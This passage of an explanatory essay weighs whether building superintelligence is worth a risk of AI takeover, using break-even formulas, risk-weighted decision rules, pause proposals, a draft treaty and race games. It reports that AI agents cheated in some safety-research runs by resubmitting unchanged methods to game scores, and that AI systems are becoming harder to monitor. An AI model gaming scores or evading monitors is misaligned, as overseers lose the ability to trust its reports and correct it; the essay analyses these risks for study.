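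They reply that they do care about other minds, including minds very unlike ours, but that an AI that took over might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It might also use up resources that other civilisations, including alien ones, needed.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that whatever replaces us must be better because it is more intelligent. But it doesn't show that an AI-run world would be worth nothing. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it would be as good as success, and that it would otherwise be worth 0. At a 20 percent risk of takeover, success must then be worth more than 1.22, which is only slightly lower than the original threshold of 1.25. Someone who is certain that an AI-run world would be as good as success has no reason to worry about takeover, except for the people it kills. And on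 a person-affecting view, the welfare of AIs that don't exist yet counts for nothing.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

An AI that resembles people might be more likely both to let them live and to make them suffer. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, a 2023 contest essay, compares two kinds of AI. One has a 99 percent chance of causing extinction and a 1 percent chance of supporting human prosperity. The other has a 90 percent chance of supporting survival, a 9 percent chance of causing extinction and a 1 percent chance of causing suffering. The essay leaves open which is better. If survival is as good as prosperity, the first AI is better only if the suffering is more than 89 times as bad as prosperity is good.

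Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have active motives to harm people, though he mentions that it might threaten them to pressure another powerful being that cared about them. Thompson's slave-owning AI would have no reason for cruelty that made people less productive, but this would protect them only while their work was valuable.

Suppose one takeover in 20 leads to an outcome as bad as success is good, and the others are worth 0. At a 20 percent risk of takeover, success must then be worth more than 1.27, only slightly above the original 1.25. If every takeover were that bad, the figure would be 1.67. The possibility of suffering therefore matters much only to people who think it would follow many takeovers, or that the worst suffering is much worse than the best life is good. Some people believe the latter. If success is worth 2, even a 1 percent overall chance of an outcome worth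 less than −60 would make going ahead worse than never building.

### When AI does not take over

The 80 percent of outcomes without an AI takeover could still include disasters. Axios lists people using AI to design biological weapons, launch devastating cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure. Governments could fight a war over the technology. A small group might also use superintelligence to seize power permanently, which would be easier if the AI did exactly what its owners told it.

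Christiano's 2023 estimates suggest how large this category could be. He put the chance of an irreversibly messed-up future at 46 percent and the chance that most humans die at 20 percent. At least 26 percentage points of the first estimate therefore cover futures in which most people live, including some that involve a takeover.

Wars, pandemics and dictatorships can happen without superintelligence too, so only the danger added by going ahead counts against it. But even if nothing else goes wrong, avoiding a takeover may bring much less than people hoped for. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and today's world is worth 1, and going ahead brings a 20 percent chance of extinction, a 40 percent chance of a world no better than today's and a 40 percent chance of a great success worth G. Going ahead is then worth 0.4 + 0.4 × G, which is more than 1 only if G is more than 1.5.

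In general, if the chance of great success is g and the rest of the 80 percent is no better than today, great success must be worth more than 1 + 0.2/g. This threshold is 2 if g is 20 percent and 3 if g is 10 percent. If half of the disappointing futures in the first example were as bad as extinction, the threshold would rise from 1.5 to 2.

Growiec and Prettner give a reason to think that avoiding takeover would by itself bring only modest benefits. They argue that slow human decisions would hold back growth, so a growth explosion requires AI to make the most important decisions, which they call a takeover even if people want it. If humans stay in charge, growth speeds up but doesn't explode. The greatest benefits come only if AI takes charge with goals that fit human flourishing and can correct those goals when they turn out to be wrong.

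Two people with similar estimates of doom can therefore expect very different benefits. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative scenarios, AI is 80 percent likely to end up in charge and would probably be benign if it did, so the chance of doom is about 15 percent and the chance of the greatest benefits is about 65 percent. In another, AI is only 30 percent likely to end up in charge but is more dangerous if it does, so the chance of doom is about 20 percent and the chance of the greatest benefits is only 10.5 percent. If the faster growth under human control makes life worth 1.1, going ahead is worthwhile only if the greatest benefits are worth more than 1.2 in the first scenario and about 2.2 in the second.

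### A good future that could have been much better

The philosopher William MacAskill sees a larger problem with counting survival as success. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he puts humanity's chance of surviving this century without extinction or permanent disempowerment above 80 percent, but expects the future to be less than 10 percent as good as it feasibly could be. Most people's idea of utopia, a world like ours without its worst flaws, might fall far short of the best that people could achieve.

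Assuming exactly an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best one, he compares the gains from solving each problem completely. Removing the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of that future, a gain of 2 percent of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 10 to 100 percent, which is a gain of 72 percent after accounting for the 80 percent chance of survival. Raising its value to just 12.5 percent would be worth as much as removing the risk to survival.

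These figures don't make going ahead a bad bet, because MacAskill compares the future with the best one possible, while the break-even formula compares it with today's world. A future worth a tenth of the best could still be many times better than today's. His argument is stronger when the alternative is waiting. If people used a delay to work out better ways to share power or treat digital minds, and this made the future a quarter better, the delay would be worth as much as one that removed a 20 percent risk of takeover.

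MacAskill is unsure how much anyone can improve the long-run future in this way, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. A critic finds the main argument "surprisingly robust" in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, but thinks the essays often speculate too much about how the future will go. The argument also depends on caring about the very long run. For a person with 40 years left to live, a cure for ageing may matter more than whether the distant future is 10 or 100 percent as good as it could be.

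### Which assumptions change the answer

Whether any of these corrections overturns the case for going ahead depends on how much success was worth before the correction. In Jones's example with 10 percent growth, a halved death rate and a γ of 2, success is worth 1.41 times the status quo. The table uses that figure with a 20 percent risk of takeover.

| Assumption | Success must exceed | Is 1.41 enough? |
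|---|---|---|
| Takeover worth 0, otherwise success | 1.25 | yes |
| Takeover worth 0.5 | 1.125 | yes |
| Takeover worth −1 | 1.5 | no |
| Takeover worth −10 | 3.75 | no |
| Takeover worth 0, half of the other futures no better than today | 1.5 | no |
| Takeover worth −1, half of the other futures no better than today | 2 | no |

Even if people survive a takeover, greater wealth alone does not justify the risk. With 10 percent growth, an unchanged death rate and γ at 2, success is worth only 1.05, so a takeover would have to be worth about 0.8 to justify a 20 percent risk. Very few people expect a takeover to leave them that well off.

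For somebody who accepts Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, success is worth 35, and almost nothing in this section changes the decision. Going ahead would be worse than never building only if a takeover were worth less than −135, or if the chance of getting those 1,400 years were below about 0.6 percent and the other futures without a takeover were no better than today.

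## Whether expected value is the right rule when everything is at stake

All these thresholds come from the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value. Under this rule, a 20 percent chance of losing everything is exactly a fifth as bad as losing everything for certain. Some people would refuse the gamble even if they agreed with every number, because they don't accept the rule.

The usual reason for using expected value as the rule is that luck evens out over many gambles. This reason fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to make up the loss.

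A better reason is that people who reject the rule also have to make odd choices. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years. Then he offers a 99.8 percent chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and cuts the chance of getting it by a thousandth.

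Each swap looks like an improvement. After 223 of them, the person has an 80 percent chance of living 10²²³ years and a 20 percent chance of dying that night. Anyone who thinks no gain could justify a 20 percent risk of death has to refuse at least one swap or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Refusing makes sense if extra years eventually add almost no value, as extra money does in Jones's model. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that all value has an upper limit. If it did, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could be almost worthless just because many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies.

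Someone who accepts every swap also ends up badly off, because after 50,000 swaps the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

That last ticket resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the loss. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such bets fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines a fanatic as someone who thinks that for any good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and that for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

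A 10 to 20 percent risk of AI takeover is too large to be a Pascal's mugging. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of about 17 percent, and nobody calls it fanatical to refuse to play. Häggström is reluctant to forbid a one in a million risk of extinction because of the worry about tiny probabilities, but that worry does not apply to the double-digit risk he sees in AI.

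The same problem can arise on the benefit side. Suppose that avoiding a takeover would leave the world no better than today, except for a one in a million chance of a future a million times as valuable. If today's world is worth 1 and a takeover 0, then at a 20 percent risk of takeover, going ahead is worth 0.8 × (1 + 1), or 1.6. Without that one in a million chance, it is worth only 0.8, which is less than today's world. Anyone who would go ahead because the future might be vastly better should check whether the case still works without that possibility.

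An obvious remedy is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result then depends on how finely people describe the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could be one likely outcome or millions of slightly different ones, each too unlikely to count. They also describe a revised rule that ignores the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties, though they think it has serious problems too. With a cut-off of one in 10,000, the revised rule would reject the gamble above. It would not rule out Bostrom's case, because a 0.7 percent chance of 1,400 years is 70 times the cut-off.

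*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, presents her argument that the far future can still matter greatly to people who ignore tiny probabilities. One researcher's chance of preventing a takeover may be tiny, but governments acting together might remove much of a 20 percent risk.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcome

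People can also turn down good odds because they care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about reaching the best. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who would enjoy the hundredth new species as much as the first. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, which is 50 on average. It seems quite rational for her to choose the first reserve, and diminishing returns can't be the reason.

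The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome, which a person is sure to do at least as well as. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of getting it. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value of a gamble is

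u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

R is a function of probability that rises steadily from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R leaves every probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person's R lowers the probabilities, for instance by squaring them.

If a takeover is worth 0 and success is worth S, launching at a 20 percent risk has the value R(0.8) × S. If R squares the probability, 0.8 becomes 0.64, so success must be worth more than 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times the status quo to justify launching. Under expected value, the threshold is 1.25 times. Pettigrew calls an exponent of 1.5 moderate. Somebody with that exponent would prefer 72 birds for certain to an 80 percent chance of 100.

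| Exponent | Success must exceed, at a 20% risk | At a 10% risk | Break-even risk if success is worth 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected value) | 1.25 | 1.11 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.17 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 16% |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.37 | 11% |

The last column uses Jones's example of faster growth and a halved death rate. Squaring makes that gamble unacceptable at a 20 percent risk, but not at 10 percent. With Bostrom's 1,400 years, squaring only lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 83 percent, so the gamble is still acceptable at either risk.

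This kind of caution matters much more when comparing launching with never building than when choosing when to launch. If launching now and launching later lead either to the same success or to nothing, the option with the better chance of success ranks higher under any version of R. The 29-year wait in Binder's model is therefore the same for cautious and bold people.

The theory can lead people to refuse free information, which is a problem for decisions about AI. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) mentions this known problem. Suppose success is worth 2, the status quo 1 and catastrophe 0, and a free test has a 10 percent chance of showing that the risk is 20 percent and a 90 percent chance of showing that it is 60 percent. Someone who squares probabilities would launch after the good result, since 0.64 × 2 is 1.28, but not after the bad one. Before the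 test, this plan has an 8 percent chance of success, a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of the status quo. Its risk-weighted value is 0.97, so the person would refuse the test and stay with the status quo. Under ordinary expected value, the plan is worth 1.06, which is better than the status quo.

Buchak defends refusing free information by arguing that it may mislead. In this example, one launch in five would end in catastrophe despite the good result. Still, it is awkward for a cautious rule to discourage people from finding out how dangerous a system is.

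The people who decide also have to choose whose attitude to risk to use, because everyone else shares the risk. Buchak would have them use the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless they know the attitude of the person they are deciding for. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since a few very cautious citizens could then block nuclear power, but he would still give cautious people extra weight. He imagines eight climbers roped together. The leader must either continue up a dangerous slope, where a fall would badly injure them all, or lead everyone safely down, and she has no time to ask what they prefer. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though she knows that five would go on and only three would turn back.

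Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a simpler reason for her to turn back, which is that people shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is. If they are right, the climbing example supports asking people before a launch, but it gives no separate reason to weight the probabilities.

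### How caution can favour extinction

Giving extra weight to the worst outcome strengthens the case against AI only if nothing is worse than a takeover. Pettigrew gives an example of how badly such weighting can go wrong for someone who counts the happiness of all future people equally. In the best of his four futures, 10 billion people at a time live extremely happy lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number suffer just as intensely for just as long. The other two are a middling future and early extinction, both worth almost nothing by comparison. He gives the best future one chance in 100,000 and makes the worst 100 times less likely.

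Preventing extinction is clearly good under expected value. But a moderately cautious rule, with an exponent of 1.5, lowers the weight on the best future to about 1 in 32 million and raises the weight on the worst from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The possible misery then counts almost five times as much as the possible happiness. A moderately cautious person should therefore support a charity that works for a painless end to humanity over one that works for a long happy future.

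Pettigrew does not say that anyone should act on this result. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral assumptions, but he stays agnostic. The result also depends on some of the numbers. With an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if the best future is made about two and a half times as valuable.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that even a very cautious person has better ways to prevent a miserable future than hastening extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. Realistic ways of hastening extinction, including a rush to advanced AI, could also make misery more likely, because AI might take control without killing everyone. They also object that future people's attitudes to risk depend on which people come to exist, so today's decision-makers can't simply adopt them. In a related objection, Andreas Mogensen argues in *Respect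 for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) that nobody has found a way to combine people's attitudes to risk that respects them properly and still works when the choice affects who will exist.

Pettigrew's result depends on the best future being very unlikely. Suppose instead that a launch has a 79 percent chance of success, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of misery as bad as success is good. With the same exponent, success gets a weight of 0.70 and misery a weight of 0.015. Risk aversion makes the launch less attractive, but it gives no reason to prefer extinction to it.

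### Taking the gamble more than once

Maximising expected value can justify a series of gambles that each look worthwhile but together make extinction almost certain. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise makes life 1.3 times as good. The rule narrowly favours using it, since 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04. It also favours using a second technology with the same odds and benefit, and any more that follow. After three such gambles, there is a 51 percent chance that people are still alive. After 20, the expected value would have more than doubled and any survivors would have lives 190 times as good as ours, but there would be only about a 1 percent chance that anyone had survived.

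Smaller risks also build up. Häggström warns against using a personal limit such as Aaronson's 2 percent to approve each new model. If Sam Altman accepted that risk for GPT-5, he would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies could do the same. After 35 releases at 2 percent each, the chance of survival is 49 percent. To keep the total risk below 2 percent over 35 releases, each would need a risk below about 1 in 1,700.

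These figures assume that the risk of each launch is independent of the others. If instead the only danger is a 20 percent chance that the usual way of training AI is fatally flawed, then surviving one launch shows that the method is safe, and the chance of surviving three is still 80 percent. In an intermediate case, every launch carries the same unknown risk, equally likely to be 1 or 39 percent. The chance of surviving three is then 60 percent, and surviving the first would lower the estimated risk of the second from 20 to about 15 percent.

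But this reassurance holds only if the second system is no more dangerous than the first, and companies build each new model to be more capable. A successful superintelligence might, however, end the series of releases by stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival, as Bostrom's and Binder's models in effect assume. Häggström's warning applies most clearly to the releases before then.

Gamblers have a rule for avoiding ruin, which the blogger Scott Alexander applies to technology in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He imagines a game in which a player either doubles or loses the stake on a coin flip, and guesses correctly 75 percent of the time. Staking everything on each flip brings the highest average winnings, but after five flips there is a 76 percent chance that the player has lost all the money. The Kelly criterion is to stake the fraction of one's money that makes it grow fastest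 in the long run, which is

q − (1 − q)/b,

where q is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked if the bet succeeds. In Alexander's game the answer is half. With an 80 percent chance of winning it is 60 percent, and even if the prize were infinite it would be no more than 80 percent.

Alexander thinks most technologies are excellent bets that risk only part of what society has. Leaded petrol and thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered. Building a technology that could destroy the world risks everything. If people took ten such gambles at even odds, their chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024. With an 80 percent chance of surviving each one, it would be about 11 percent.

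Alexander's advice is good where people can divide a gamble into smaller ones and recover from a loss, but nobody can stake 60 percent of humanity on a superintelligence. People also can't use the Kelly criterion to decide how much risk of extinction to accept, because it forbids staking everything unless success is certain. Alexander doesn't rule out every such gamble, since even the first vaccination had some minute chance of killing everyone. The criterion does because it maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. When γ is close to 1, Jones uses almost the same logarithmic curve, but he gives death a finite value, and people in his model would accept a 35 percent risk of extinction for faster growth alone.

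### Odds that nobody knows

Many people dislike a gamble more when they don't know the odds. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, they would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. This preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion, conflicts with the principle that only the average estimate of the odds matters for a single choice.

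One way to allow for uncertainty about the risk is to use the worst plausible estimate. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 39 percent, success must be worth more than 1/0.61, or 1.64, instead of the 1.25 required at the average risk of 20 percent. A milder rule uses the midpoint between the average and the worst estimate. The risk is then 29.5 percent, and success must be worth more than 1.42, slightly above Jones's 1.41.

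Using the worst plausible estimate is difficult because it requires deciding which estimates are plausible. If Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent counts, success must be worth 10,000 times the status quo to justify going ahead. Nobody knows the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic without superintelligence either, so a consistent pessimist would have to use the worst plausible estimates for those risks too, which would lower the value of the status quo.

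The economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis could fail when the odds of catastrophe are unknown. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he points out that people can't learn the probability of extreme disasters from experience, because they have seen too few of them. This leaves a "fat tail", in which the probability falls only slowly as outcomes become worse. He roughly estimated a 5 percent chance that global warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it would exceed 20°C. With a fat tail and standard assumptions about risk aversion, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the future can become infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Weitzman keeps the benefit finite by putting a limited but very large value on avoiding the end of civilisation, and the conclusions then depend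 heavily on that value.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. People's utility must fall without limit as their consumption approaches zero, and the probability of almost zero consumption must not shrink too fast. In the simplified version that Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives, the probability density of a very low consumption c is proportional to cᵏ. For γ above 1, expected utility is then finite only if

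γ < k + 2.

For example, if k is 1, the expected loss is finite when γ is 2 and infinite when γ is 3.5. He finds the first assumption unrealistic because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of it hitting Earth.

The break-even formula avoids the dismal theorem by giving a takeover a finite value, and a 20 percent chance is too large to count as the tail of a distribution. The theorem could matter if the suffering after a takeover had no limit. But a world without superintelligence might also have some small chance of limitless suffering, and if both expected losses are infinite, comparing them doesn't show which option is better. Nordhaus notes that an infinite expected loss doesn't necessarily change which policy is best, for instance if no policy could prevent the worst outcomes.

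### Several catastrophes at once

Judging AI risk in isolation can also give the wrong answer, because people face other threats and have to pay for protection against them too. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters that would each halve consumption on a known future date. Suppose γ is 2. If only one disaster threatens, people should be willing to give up 33 percent of consumption, both now and on that date, to prevent it. If both threaten, preventing one is worth 40 percent, because the other will leave people poorer, so each dollar will matter more. Preventing both is worth 60 percent rather than 80, because the first sacrifice makes the second more painful.

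If each disaster costs 35 percent to prevent, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the best policy is to prevent exactly one. Martin and Pindyck roughly apply their method to seven threats, not including AI, and find that preventing each one seems worth its cost on its own. At a γ of 2, however, the best policy leaves out climate change and earthquakes. At a γ of 4, it includes preventing a climate catastrophe but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. A long delay to superintelligence could be among the most expensive protective measures ever taken, so governments should compare it with the others before committing to it.

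Each measure against an extinction threat is worth more when measures against the other threats are also in place, although people still have to pay for them all. If AI were the only threat and carried a 20 percent risk, removing that risk would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If a second, independent threat also carried a 20 percent risk, removing only the AI risk would raise the chance from 64 to 80 percent, a gain of 16 points. Removing both risks would add 36 points, more than twice as much as removing one.

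Martin and Pindyck also allow for one project that prevents several disasters, and a well-behaved superintelligence might do that. Suppose it would end every other threat to humanity's future. On Ord's estimates, those threats pose a combined risk of about 7.4 percent a century, so without superintelligence the chance of avoiding them all would fall to 80 percent after about 290 years. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, launching at a 20 percent risk can be better than never launching, but humanity would have nearly three centuries to look for a way to lower that risk first.

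## Whether delay would make AI safer in practice

Waiting helps only if the risk of a launch falls in the meantime and somebody can make everyone wait. The timing models assume both. Bostrom's formula uses a yearly percentage by which research cuts the risk, but the figures in his table, from 0.1 to 90 percent, are illustrative, not measured.

### How fast research reduces the risk

Some of the most encouraging recent evidence comes from AI agents that do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set such agents to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip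 and checked its scores on several tests.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers had also submitted ideas, and the agents surpassed the best human idea after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour and a human $150. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of about 150, but it still suggests that a year of delay could soon allow much more research than it used to.

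The agents' score doesn't measure how much safer their research would make AI. It measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. Closing half the gap on a deception test might halve the risk of takeover, or it might do nothing if a superintelligence would fail in ways that no test covers. Chen and colleagues picked failures that public tests could already measure, and they caution that their results don't directly apply to overall alignment. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Such cheating would be harder to catch on problems with no clear score.

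Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, points the other way. Developers can't guarantee that an AI agent will behave, so they often have a second AI model read its actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", so developers need monitoring more just as it is getting harder.

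This isn't a yearly rate either. Weaker monitoring makes a dangerous system more likely to escape notice, but nobody knows how much that adds to the risk of takeover. AISI also observed the trend while companies were making their models steadily more capable, so the trend is poor evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

### What a delay has to stop

Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, while growing capabilities raise it by 15 percent. The risk then grows by 3.5 percent a year (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035), so a 20 percent risk becomes almost 24 percent after five years. If capabilities had stood still, the same research would have cut it to about 12 percent.

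Delay could make the launch more dangerous if companies spend the extra years building stronger systems. The 15 percent is invented, but METR considers today's models low-risk mainly because their capabilities are limited, which is a reason to worry about something like it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

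Freezing capabilities too early could also hold back safety research, because researchers may learn little from weak systems. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason. He compares trying to solve alignment with the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk". He goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

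Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two of slowdown would be anywhere near enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, even with AI speeding up the research.

The two men could agree on how fast the risk would fall and still disagree about whether a year or two of delay is enough, because that might be plenty of time to halve the risk but far too little to bring it close to zero. If two years of work halved a 20 percent risk, the risk would be falling by 29 percent a year, and in Bostrom's basic model people should wait a little over three years. Reaching 1 percent at that rate would take almost nine years. To reach it in two years, the risk would have to fall by 78 percent a year.

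### How a pause can backfire

A pause, or a campaign for one, could also do harm. Bostrom lists 14 ways this could happen.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Even a well-timed pause may never end. Bostrom points out that the people in charge will usually not be very old or very ill, so they may personally gain from waiting a few more decades. Their successors will be in the same position when those decades have passed.

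Other dangers arise because the work continues elsewhere. Careful developers stop, while less scrupulous ones carry on abroad or in secret. An exemption for national security would push research into the armed forces. Countries that sign an agreement might cheat, or fight over accusations of cheating. If a pause stops large training runs but chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. For example, if the effective computing power that a given budget buys doubled every year, developers could use 32 times as much for the same money after five years.

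A pause could also do damage while it lasts. It would prolong people's exposure to dangers that better AI might have reduced, and it might cause a recession that leaves people fighting over a smaller economy. Badly written rules could add paperwork without improving safety, and enforcing rules well requires a powerful system of control that a future government could abuse.

A campaign for a pause has risks even if it fails. If people ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, those who gave them lose credibility. Talk of AI's strategic importance may make governments race harder. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and AI companies may unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign could also bring more money for safety work.

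These are real dangers, but many exist without a pause. Armed forces already want AI and governments already compete over it, so only the harm a pause adds counts against pausing. The dangers also can't simply be added together, because a pause can't both collapse through cheating and last forever.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a five-year pause would cut the risk of AI takeover from 20 percent to 10 percent if it worked, but raise it to 30 percent if it backfired. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival and ignores background risk, the pause is worth trying if it is more likely to work than to backfire. For people alive today, about 4 percent of whom would die during the pause, it is worth trying only if the chance of backfiring is below about one in three.

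### Who would do the pausing

Bostrom thinks the likelihood of these failures depends heavily on who stops. He finds one option relatively attractive, which is for the leading developer to use its lead to work on safety. This needs no new regulator, and it can't last forever because it ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

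If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a six-month delay would cut a 20 percent risk only to 19 percent. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once the system exists, and on that schedule the same delay would cut the risk to about 13 percent. A short lead is therefore much more useful if he is right about the burst.

A national moratorium could last longer, but it would add bureaucracy, tempt the government to exempt the military and be more likely to last too long. Bostrom has more trust in a moratorium that officials design for practical reasons than in one that grows out of a popular movement against AI. Regulators could instead allow a launch once a system meets set safety standards. He thinks this might be better in theory, but that it would be hard to write the standards precisely enough.

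An international ban with good inspection and no military exemption would avoid some of these problems, but it would also be the hardest to end, because development could not continue in any country. A more modest deal might suspend large training runs in the United States and China for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, want the full international ban. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI.

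The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run would be dangerous, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power every year.

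Enforcement of the draft agreement depends on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. The agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, and countries that refused to join could face sanctions.

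The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues answers several of Bostrom's objections. Chip monitoring makes cheating harder, the research ban limits how far AI capabilities jump when a pause ends, and global coverage leaves developers fewer countries to move to. The agreement does less about the danger that a pause becomes permanent, since the ban lasts until people can build superintelligence safely and nobody knows when that will be. Research is also much harder to police than chips, because an algorithm can be an idea in somebody's head. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course would create more. They also admit that the political will doesn't yet exist and that technical progress could make the agreement less effective.

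### "Others will build it anyway"

Scher and colleagues mention that Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he thinks it would happen without him. If he is right, staying out would not prevent superintelligence, so his company's decision should depend on how its participation changes the risk.

Amodei believes a careful company can lower the risk for everybody. He thinks the odds depend on how people build AI, so he rejects the picture of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But he admits that this influence works best when a company is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

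Whether a careful company does good or harm by taking part can depend on whether its example lowers the risk more than the added competition raises it. Suppose the rest of the industry would launch at a 20 percent risk, and the company's example cuts this by a tenth, to 18 percent. Suppose also that each year of research before launch cuts the risk by a tenth. If the added competition brings the launch forward by a year, the risk returns to 20 percent (18/0.9). With a launch two years earlier, it rises to about 22 percent, and the company has made the world less safe. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports his strategy, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

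Even when one company would reduce the risk by joining the race, going ahead can still be the wrong choice for humanity, because the risk might fall much further if all the companies stopped. Governments therefore have a reason to end the race if each company is joining because others will build AI anyway.

### Two states that can race or pause

Governments can say that other countries, usually China or the United States, will build advanced AI too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game-theory model to test whether two purely self-interested states have to race.

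Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses works more slowly, but its AI is perfectly safe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C, so a C of 3 means this catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

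If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while its rival pauses effectively adds 0.15 to its lead. If the two states are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

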